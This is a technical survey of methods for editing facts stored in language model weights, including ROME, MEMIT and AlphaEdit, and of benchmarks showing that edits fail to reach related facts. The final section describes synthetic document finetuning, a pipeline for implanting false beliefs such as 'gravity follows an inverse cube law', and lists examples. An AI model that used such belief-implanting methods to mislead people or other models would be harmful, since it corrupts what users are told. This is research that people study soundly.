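A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix, W. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats W as a memory. The input vector to W is a key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value stored under that key. In an unedited model, the key for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves a value that helps later layers produce "Paris".

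Before changing any weights to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME computes a key for the tower and a value that leads to "Rome". For the key, it runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower", records the vector that enters W at the last token, and takes the average. For the value, it searches for a vector v that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" when v replaces the layer's output at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

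The key identifies only the subject, and the value v encodes the relation "is in the city of". So v replaces everything the layer used to return for the tower, including whatever it contributed to answers about the tower's height or builder. Only the penalty on "Eiffel Tower is a" directly protects those answers.

### The rank-one update

The last step is to change W so that k retrieves v. Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that disturbs other stored values least. Let K be a matrix whose columns are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and let C = KKᵀ, which records how heavily those keys use each direction. ROME requires the new matrix Ŵ to satisfy Ŵk = v exactly, and among the matrices that do, it minimizes the total squared error on the keys in K. The solution is

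Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k cancels the denominator and leaves Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For any other key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every output therefore moves along the same direction, v − Wk, so the update has rank one. How far an output moves depends on how much q overlaps with k after C⁻¹ scales down the directions that other keys use heavily.

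A small example shows the effect of C⁻¹. Suppose keys have two coordinates, and the sample contains a hundred keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). Then C is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. If the tower's key is (1, 1), C⁻¹k is (0.01, 1). The edit changes the output for the tower's key by the full amount, the output for (0, 1) by 99% of that amount, and the output for each of the hundred common keys by only 1%. Without C⁻¹, the output for every key in the sample would change by half the full amount, and the total squared change across the sample would be about 25 times as large. ROME minimizes this total, so it can still damage a fact whose key is rare.

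### From one edit to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands at once. It drops the exact requirement and minimizes the combined squared error on old and new associations. If K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the differences between the wanted values and the present ones, the change to W is

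Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old associations get. For a single new key k, the update makes a fraction s/(1 + s) of the wanted change, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the two-coordinate example, with C₀ equal to C, s is 1.01 and the update makes about half of the wanted change.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in the model GPT-J. It calculates the hidden state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8, then edits the layers in ascending order. It designs the edit to layer 3 to make up a sixth of the difference between the current and target states, the edit to layer 4 to make up a fifth of what remains, and so on, with the edit to layer 8 designed to make up the rest.

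AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, aims to leave preserved facts completely unchanged. Let K₀ hold the keys of 100,000 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit builds a projection matrix P that removes every direction those keys use, so that PK₀ = 0, and applies ΔP in place of Δ. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns the same values as before for all the preserved keys. AlphaEdit is free to choose the Δ that best fits the new facts, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits.

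In the two-coordinate example this would rule out any edit, because the sampled keys use both directions. Real layers have thousands of directions, but sampled keys rarely leave any of them completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only what the sample represents. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original results for 2,000 edits. Even so, on Llama 3 8B the share of correct answers about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell from 89% to 69%. After 5,000 edits, the four models tested preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers have a different design, AlphaEdit failed within the first 2,000 edits.

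### What the calculation leaves out

In all three methods, the calculation rewards the new answer for the edited subject and discourages changes to a sample of other outputs. It has no term for what follows from the new fact. When ROME changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, for example, it doesn't also train the model to say that the tower is in Italy or that people nearby speak Italian.

In AGM terms, ROME guarantees Success for one key, since Ŵk = v holds exactly, but it does not guarantee Closure. The tower's country may change if the model derives it from the city, but the calculation does not require a separately memorized country to change. AlphaEdit chooses its protected sample at random, before the correction is known, so the sample may include facts that ought to change.

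Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so editing in one statement may not affect an equivalent one. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits because they have different subjects and therefore different keys. Some consequences of an edit do appear in the model's text, but they are partly guesswork. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, which the edit makes more plausible but does not imply.

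*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B on Cohen and colleagues' test of ripple effects. ROME scored 0.145 and AlphaEdit scored 0.168, while retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 0.438.

### Why the second hop misses the edit

The order in which a model looks up facts helps explain these failures. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected 82,020 two-hop queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped queries that a model could answer with part of the question missing, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared queries that a model answered correctly with those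 where it knew both facts but failed to combine them.

To find out when the model identifies John Lennon, the researchers took the hidden state at the word "Imagine" from one layer and inserted it into a different prompt that invites the model to name and describe an entity. If the model wrote about Lennon, the state already encoded his identity. This method revealed the bridge entity (here, Lennon) in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly with states from early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the query. For queries that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 of 40 on average, and the answer at layer 16.9.

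Biran and colleagues suspected that some queries fail because the model identifies the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs. They tested this by back-patching, which means copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the model from there. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token.

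These percentages are an upper limit on what the technique could achieve, because a query counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. In failed queries the bridge entity appeared later on average in four of the models but slightly earlier in the other two, so the timing evidence is also mixed. Still, the success of back-patching suggests the early layers often hold a fact that the later layers lack.

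*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) connects the findings of Biran and colleagues, who did not edit any facts, to knowledge editing. In its example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model then answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

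They examined how GPT-J answers such questions before any edit. When the question only implies the subject, as Picasso implies Spain, information about that subject peaks at the last token in layers 15 to 17, and the answer peaks in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the implied subject in the feed-forward outputs of layers 17 to 21 made the answer less likely, while suppressing an irrelevant word had almost no effect. So GPT-J retrieves the capital from deeper layers when the question implies Spain than when the question names it. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, which leaves the deeper copy of the old fact in place.

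The position of the edited fact in the chain therefore matters. The question "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" names the tower, so the edited layers can supply Rome early, and the later layers need only the unedited fact that Rome is in Italy. The question "In which city is the tower that bears Gustave Eiffel's name?" only implies the tower, so the model must first identify it. By then the computation has passed the edited layers, and the deeper ones may still supply Paris.

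A written reasoning trace avoids this obstacle. Once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", it processes the name from the first layer upwards. Biran and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting to work far better than back-patching on multi-hop questions.

### Spread by similarity

Some edits do spread, though often to the wrong places. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that an edit affects other facts to the extent that the model stores them in similar parameters. They measure this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability lists how much that probability would rise with a small increase in each weight. For an original fact x and a related fact y, with queries q and answers a,

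GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A small gradient step that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely when the cosine is positive, and leaves it almost unchanged when the cosine is near zero. ROME and MEMIT don't simply follow the gradient, so we need experiments to find out whether GradSim predicts their effects.

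The team edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with both methods and tested facts that should have changed as a result. The correlation between GradSim and success on those facts reached 0.85. They then looked at three kinds of failure, using an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation:** The edited models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the original and negated statements are very similar, so raising the probability of "Syria" in one raises it in the other.
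- **Over-ripple:** Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models answer "Syria" when the answer should be Arabic. "Syria" has a higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than "Arabic" does, even as an answer to the question about language.
- **Cross-lingual transfer:** After an edit in English or Chinese, the bilingual model Baichuan mostly fails to give the new answer in the other language. Here the similarities are close to zero.

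Qin and colleagues summarize all three as failures of low similarity, but this describes only the cross-lingual case well. In the negation case, high similarity causes the trouble. The edit pushes the model towards both asserting and denying that DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, and a model that does both violates Consistency. In the cross-lingual case, the edit reaches only one of two sentences that mean the same thing. In both cases, how similarly the model stores two sentences is a poor guide to how they are logically related.

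The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. GradSim also did not correlate significantly with the results on facts that should have stayed the same, so it is better at predicting whether an edit carries over to a consequence than whether it changes an unrelated fact.

### Repairs aimed at the second hop

If the model retrieves implied facts from deeper layers, one remedy is to edit those layers too. Zhang and colleagues did this by making a second edit with a two-hop prompt, such as one that refers to Spain through one of its citizens. Two later methods are more selective about what they change.

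*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two roles for neurons in feed-forward layers. Value neurons directly raise the probability of the answer, and query neurons activate value neurons in later layers. When the team switched off the 100 most important query neurons in layers 16 and 18 of GPT-J, performance on two-hop questions fell by 46% and 62% respectively. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 dropped from 77 to 17. The ACE method ranks layers by their importance for each role and edits the top-ranked layers for both.

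Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, look for a circuit, the small set of connections that the model uses for a particular chain of facts. Their method, MCircKE, starts with a multi-hop prompt, such as one asking for the head of state of football coach Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. It compares this with the same prompt about Lionel Messi and scores each connection by how much it contributes to the difference in output. It keeps the few thousand highest-scoring connections and fine-tunes only the parts of the model they involve, including both attention and feed-forward layers.

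Both teams used questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about edited facts. The table shows the percentage the edited models answered correctly. CaKE is an earlier method that trains the model on generated multi-hop examples of the new fact.

| Repair | Model | Best earlier method tested | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | GPT-J | 38.6 (MEMIT) | 46.5 |
| ACE | Qwen3-8B | 28.8 (ROME) | 58.2 |
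| MCircKE | GPT-2 Large | 35.0 (CaKE) | 50.4 |
| MCircKE | GPT-2 XL | 40.5 (CaKE) | 49.0 |
| MCircKE | GPT-J | 56.3 (CaKE) | 59.3 |
| MCircKE | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 (ROME) | 46.2 |

The two GPT-J rows are not comparable because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the unedited model answered reliably and added worked examples to the prompts. Their headline gains, 9.44 points on GPT-J and 37.46 on Qwen3-8B, are relative to the PMET method, which was not the strongest competitor on either model. On GPT-J, MEMIT beat ACE by 64.3% to 45.3% when only one fact in the chain had changed, but ACE did better when several had changed.

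The best evidence for MCircKE is a comparison on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large. Updating the circuit gave 68% accuracy on multi-hop questions, against 39% for updating the whole model, 26% for only the feed-forward layers, and 15% for an equal number of random connections. The low score for feed-forward layers alone suggests that an edit must change the connections that carry the new fact to the answer as well as store the fact. But MCircKE's advantage over CaKE shrinks from 15 points on GPT-2 Large to 3 on GPT-J, and even with the repair, most models get about half the questions wrong.

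Both methods also require knowing in advance what kind of question to prepare for. ACE finds its layers by running the model on the benchmark's multi-hop questions, and MCircKE finds its circuit from an existing multi-hop prompt. But closure also covers consequences that nobody thought to list. Circuits for different facts overlap more than chance would predict, so Zhao and colleagues suggest reusing them to save computation, though they have not tested whether a reused circuit works for new facts. They also tested only one edit at a time, and thousands of edits might interfere with each other where they share connections.

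## What happens to related facts after a weight edit

Early tests of weight editing checked whether the model gave the new answer, whether it still did so when the question was reworded, and whether facts about other subjects stayed the same. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could pass all three tests and still place it in France. Two benchmarks from 2023 also tested related facts, and weight edits did badly on both.

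### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen and colleagues built their benchmark, RippleEdits, around six criteria. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Apply general rules to the new fact | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | Combine the new fact with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
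| Compositionality II | Combine it with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Apply it to the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Keep other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same |

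The first four criteria test Closure, and the last two test locality among facts close to the edit.

The 4,000 edits come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. Half are recent additions to the database. The team made the other half false by swapping the object of a true triple for another of the same type, which could make London the capital of France. They wrote question templates and inference rules by hand for 54 relations, then generated 19 to 27 test questions per edit on average. They scored only edits that had worked on the direct question. They also included only test questions that the model could handle before the edit, so missing knowledge does not explain the low scores.

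Weight edits scored between 38 and 66% on average, depending on the model, the method and the type of fact. Scores for aliases were always at least 87%. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 27% on logical generalization and 38% on each kind of composition. It also scored only 38% on relation specificity, so it disrupted most of the other facts the model had known about the subject. This is consistent with ROME's method, which replaces everything a layer returns for the subject's name. On GPT-J, ROME scored 54% on logical generalization for random facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts.

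For comparison, Cohen and colleagues stated the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This in-context edit beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In samples of 200 failures on LLaMA, the model abstained, for example by answering "unknown", in 71% of cases with the in-context edit and 45% with ROME. It gave a wrong or irrelevant answer more often with ROME (34.5% against 18%).

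The second benchmark, *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), tests longer chains of two to four facts from Wikidata. It includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. One chain runs from the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, to his employer, Pixar, to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Wikidata lists the university as Watt's employer, so the answer to "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" should now be "Beijing".

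The dataset has 9,218 chains with invented edits like these, and 1,868 with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new British prime minister. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly. The table shows the percentages for GPT-J on 3,000 of the invented cases. The unedited model is scored against the original answers.

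| Model | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | n/a | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After a ROME edit, GPT-J could usually state each fact in the chain but rarely the conclusion. Writing out the reasoning raised its score from 7.4% to 19.9%, as one would expect if part of the problem is that the model looks up the second fact too late. In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected the set of 3,000 cases because some conflicted with others. Those conflicts matter mainly when one model receives the edits for many cases, but the scores above come from editing for one case at a time.

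### Free generation and long runs of edits

These results defined the question for later research, but the models were weak and each received only a few edits. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and stricter scoring.

Many earlier evaluations used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each prediction. If the answer is "New Orleans", the model is given "New" before it has to predict "Orleans". Ren and colleagues instead let the models write freely, up to 50 tokens for ordinary models and 1,024 for a reasoning model. A second language model judged whether the answer matched the reference, and it agreed with human judges on 96% of 250 sampled cases.

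The experiments covered single edits, where each edit starts from the original model, and sequential edits, where one model receives them all in turn. They also included a retrieval baseline called Selective Contextual Reasoning, which stores the new facts as text, searches for the ones relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. It is therefore an in-context edit with a search step. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after more than 1,000 sequential edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset.

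| Method | Reliability | Reworded questions | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Retrieval | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

ROME's reliability fell from 73% after 10 edits to 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT's held at 71% until 500 edits but had collapsed by 1,000. AlphaEdit stayed reliable longest on this model, but on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B it scored almost zero after sequential edits.

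After a single edit, portability was only 9% for ROME, 10% for AlphaEdit and 13% for MEMIT. The failure to update a fact's consequences is therefore not caused by accumulating edits. Larger models did no better. On Qwen3-14B, single ROME edits reached 68% reliability and 5% portability, while retrieval reached 49% reliability and 35% portability.

The judge compared the model's answers to unrelated questions with the dataset's reference answers, so the locality scores measure the share of those answers that were right. The unedited model scored 14.3%, whereas it would have scored 100% if locality were the share of answers that stay the same. AlphaEdit's 8.4% means that the number of right answers fell by about two-fifths, not that 92% of unrelated answers changed.

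Ren and colleagues also compared each answer with the unedited model's answer. After sequential edits, AlphaEdit left 1.3% of unrelated answers exactly the same, and retrieval left 46%. This measure is too strict because it counts harmless rewording as a change. The real damage from AlphaEdit is probably between the two measures, and both show more damage from AlphaEdit than from retrieval.

Another experiment put the retrieved facts in the edited models' prompts as well. Given the relevant facts, the unedited Llama correctly answered 46.4% of the questions about consequences, while the model that had gone through all of AlphaEdit's edits answered only 26.8%. After 10 edits the gap was much smaller, with 47.9% for the unedited model and 43.6% for the edited one. So the long run of edits had also weakened the model's ability to reason from a fact in its prompt.

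Retrieval took almost no time per edit, compared with about 14 seconds for AlphaEdit, but it then took about twice as long to answer each question.

### Small changes in weak directions

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the collapse. A feed-forward layer turns an input x into h = φ(Wx), where φ is a simple nonlinear function, and an edit replaces W with W + ΔW. To see how large the resulting change is, they ran n texts through the unedited model and put the hidden states, centred on their mean, into a matrix H. The singular value decomposition of H gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σₖ. The hidden states typically vary by σₖ/√n along direction k. If an edit shifts a hidden state by cₖ in that direction, the shift relative to normal variation is

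Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

They prove that among shifts of equal size, the relative change is largest where the singular value σₖ is smallest. For layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B and 100,000 texts, the singular values ranged from 0.0000034 to 194. A shift of 0.01 would be 1.6% of the normal variation in the strongest direction and about 940,000 times the normal variation in the weakest.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

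- **Dimensional collapse:** The hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. The team found this pattern in every model they measured.
- **Small perturbations:** A single edit changes the hidden states little enough for a linear approximation to be informative. This held in most edited layers of the Llama models, and less evenly in an older model, T5.
- **Stable directions:** The directions stay roughly the same over a short run of edits. This held for the strong directions early on, but the weak ones drifted quickly.

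If the directions stay fixed and every edit pushes the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues expect drift to make the distortion worse.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of Rₖ, so its importance depends on whether the weak directions affect the model's answers. There is little evidence that they do. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Rₖ exceeded 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in nearly every layer measured. In layer 5 the average was 339 for all three methods, even though ROME failed within 50 edits and AlphaEdit still worked after more than 1,000.

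Over a series of edits, higher amplification correlated with lower portability for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.81), but not for AlphaEdit. Since amplification and damage both grow as edits accumulate, they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The team calls the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. The theory also doesn't explain why portability is low after a single edit. The order in which a model looks up facts explains that better.

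### Edits to a reasoning model

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, weight edits were less reliable than on the ordinary Llama model. The table shows percentages on ZsRE.

| Method | Reliability, single edits | Portability, single edits | Reliability, sequential edits | Portability, sequential edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36 | 18.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 8.9 | 46 | 7.6 |
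| Retrieval | 85 | 41.9 | 90 | 45.3 |

ROME's portability of 18.0% is about twice its score on the ordinary Llama model. A written trace may have helped the model combine facts, as it did on MQuAKE, but AlphaEdit shows no such gain. Sequential ROME edits also lowered the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 50.7% after 10 edits and to zero after 100. AlphaEdit left the average almost unchanged, at 53.1%.

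Ren and colleagues report that reasoning often leads an edited model back to outdated knowledge. They illustrate this with individual traces but don't count how often it happens. In one case, an edit changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis to "Hornax". The model began its trace with the new name, then treated Hornax as the name of the star and concluded that the constellation was Hercules. The edit had made "Hornax" the likely first word, but the model drew on knowledge the edit had not changed for the rest of the trace.

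A model can also reject an edited fact in its reasoning trace without recovering the true one. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, the model began its trace with "Dagobert?", then changed its answer to the Frankish king Clovis I. The correct answer, from Greek myth, is Oedipus.

Both cases violate the Success postulate, but the first might count as reasonable under a theory of non-prioritized revision. A single edit leaves in place the many beliefs that support Hercules, and these give a believer some reason to reject "Hornax".

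### The way back to Hogwarts

Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) measured in *ThinkEval* how easily someone can reconstruct an old fact from related facts. They used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edit scored 1.000 on the usual measure of direct success. But the model still placed Harry in Gryffindor, a Hogwarts house, so someone who asks for Harry's house and then for that house's school can recover the old answer.

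To find such routes, the team asked the model to reason step by step about a fact, then split its reasoning into triples and joined them into a graph. People removed false triples and added missing ones. For Harry Potter, they extended the graph until it had 100 paths to Hogwarts, each with up to five questions. After the edit, 80 of the 100 paths still led to Hogwarts.

Their measure, Indirect Fact Recovery, compares each path before and after the edit. For a path of n questions, let R be the product of the probabilities that the unedited model assigns to the original answer at each step, and let R′ be the same product after the edit. Indirect Fact Recovery is the average of R′/R over all paths, weighted by 1/√n so that shorter paths count more.

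Suppose the unedited model gave every original answer with certainty. After the edit, it answers "Hogwarts" to the direct question 20% of the time. It always places Harry in Gryffindor, and it assigns Gryffindor to Hogwarts 80% of the time. The two ratios are 0.2 and 0.8, so the score for these two paths is

(0.2 + 0.8/√2) / (1 + 1/√2) ≈ 0.45

In the experiment, the score was 0.20 for the direct question, 0.81 for paths of two questions, 0.74 for paths of three and 0.40 for paths of five. Longer paths have more links that can fail.

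Baser and colleagues then tested five editing methods on 1,406 paths. They also measured preservation, which compares the model's answers about neighbouring facts, excluding those about the edited subject, before and after an edit. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 0.89 for preservation and 0.51 for recovery. ROME scored lower on both, with 0.69 for preservation and 0.13 for recovery. ROME's low recovery is therefore weak evidence of a coherent update, because a path breaks whether the model changes its answer about Harry's house or can no longer recall which school Gryffindor belongs to.

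To do well on both measures, a model has to give up facts about Harry, such as his house, and keep facts about everything else. This treats the other facts as more entrenched, but the edit does not require that ranking. Someone who learned that Harry attended Ilvermorny could instead conclude that Gryffindor is an Ilvermorny house. Also, not all the paths strictly imply the old fact, because the team kept any path that made it plausible.

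### What should follow from an edit

Hase and colleagues' main criticism of model editing research is that the right consequences of an edit are often undetermined, for several reasons. A benchmark that accepts only one answer may therefore penalize a rational model for giving another.

New information often fits many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both of some other nationality. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street does not determine the new address. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but often nobody can tell which one that is.

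The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs, as in the philosopher Carl Hempel's paradox of the ravens. Suppose every raven you have seen is black, and only one object in the world remains unseen. If that object is a green apple, you can be sure that all ravens are black. If millions of other objects remain unseen, seeing the apple gives you almost no evidence of that. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before calling its conclusions wrong.

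Missing context adds to the problem. The edit to Harry Potter's school does not specify whether he always attended Ilvermorny or transferred there. If he transferred, he was still in Gryffindor in the past, and many of the related facts that lead back to Hogwarts do not contradict the edit.

The benchmarks have cases of this kind. A model that learns that James Watt created *WALL-E*, a 2008 film, could conclude that this is not the James Watt who died in 1819, or that the film's creator worked for Pixar. MQuAKE accepts only "Beijing" as the answer. RippleEdits has a similar difficulty with Prince's new sibling, Carminowe. In one example Prince's mother stays the same, but Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings share a mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too.

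Hase and colleagues also object that nearly all evaluations turn a model's true answers into false ones. Earlier research found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes, so high reliability on invented edits may overstate how well a method would correct a real error. The recent facts in RippleEdits and the real changes in MQuAKE are closer to what someone correcting a model needs.

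### A test with known answers

The Bayesian testbed of Hase and colleagues avoids undetermined answers because the correct probability of each consequence is known. Their language model had 83 million parameters and had memorized over 90% of the 100,000 facts about its partly invented world. They then edited the model by fine-tuning, limiting the change to each edited feed-forward matrix to rank one.

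One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. In this world, that should change her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not update its beliefs about her occupation to match. The table covers all the edits that, like this one, should change the most probable answer to another question about the same subject.

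| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: agreement with the Bayesian answer | 90% | 100% |
| Its consequence: agreement with the Bayesian answer | 97% | 1% |
| Its consequence: average error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject: agreement with the Bayesian answer | 91% | 90% |

The edits had almost no effect on other subjects, but they also almost never changed what should follow from the edited fact. Logical coherence was poor before the edits and got slightly worse. A model that completed "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university did not reliably judge the statement that she was educated there to be true. Over all edits, the average error on such true-or-false statements rose from 0.40 to 0.52, while errors on negations and on "and" and "or" statements barely changed.

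A model this small is poor at logic to begin with. The team tried only one editing method and acknowledges that a larger model might do better. The 1% score is strong evidence that fine-tuning on a single fact can fail completely where the right answer is known, but it does not predict how a current commercial model would score.

### Which failures survive the criticism

The collapse after many edits is clearly damage, because no interpretation of the new facts requires a model to lose its ability to do mathematics or to get every unrelated question wrong.

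The drop on MQuAKE also remains evidence of incoherence, whatever the best response to the news about James Watt would be. An edited model that names Watt as the creator, the University of Glasgow as his employer and Beijing as the university's headquarters is committed to answering "Beijing" unless it gives up one of those claims. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled every fact in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. In most cases, then, it asserted the premises and missed the conclusion, which violates Closure regardless of which claims are true. Part of that gap reflects a general weakness at combining facts, since the unedited model answered only 40.5% of the questions. The further drop to 7.4% followed the edit.

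Other results are less secure. Some of the paths in ThinkEval could remain open even after a perfectly rational revision, so its recovery scores are better for comparing methods than for judging any one of them. RippleEdits marks abstentions as wrong, even though "unknown" is the right answer when an edit doesn't settle a question. Abstentions made up a larger share of the failures for in-context edits, so the benchmark may understate how well those edits did.

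The same doubt applies to the retrieval baseline's 46.4% portability, because some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. The comparison with AlphaEdit's 8.6% is more reliable, since both methods answered the same questions and were scored against the same reference answers. Undetermined questions could lower both scores, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 38 points.

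## Training on documents that treat the new fact as true

A weight edit calculated from a single sentence contains no information about what follows from that sentence. Synthetic document finetuning is meant to supply that information. A language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where the new fact is true, and the model being corrected trains on them. This also changes the weights, but through ordinary training on text rather than a calculated update to a few layers.

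### Writing the documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a pipeline with four steps:

1. **Describe the world.** A description of several paragraphs, called the universe context, sets out the new fact with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. **Generate documents.** A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas for each type. It writes the documents, criticizes them and revises them.
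3. **Add ordinary text.** The team mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document also starts with a fixed tag, which the model reads but does not learn to produce. Without these precautions, the model brings up the new fact in unrelated conversations.
4. **Fine-tune.** The model learns to predict all this text, as it did in pre-training.

Training on one fact used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 to generate. Belief in the fact usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

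For the Eiffel Tower, the description might state that engineers moved the tower from Paris to Rome last year. The documents could then include a review of a trattoria beside the tower, an Italian safety report on its lifts, and a Paris guidebook with a page on the empty site. Several of these state consequences that a single-fact edit leaves out. The description also specifies whether the tower moved or always stood in Rome, which the AGM postulates leave open. Slocum and colleagues use long descriptions for a similar reason: if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a reader would need to know whether the year was still the same length.

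This only partly supplies Closure, because no collection of documents covers every consequence. The model has to generalize to the rest, and varied documents help. In one experiment, the team kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the universe context. Variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. The documents' realism mattered less than their consistency with the description, and attributing the claims to well-known institutions made no clear difference.

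### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the facts by how plausible the model would find them.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
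| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

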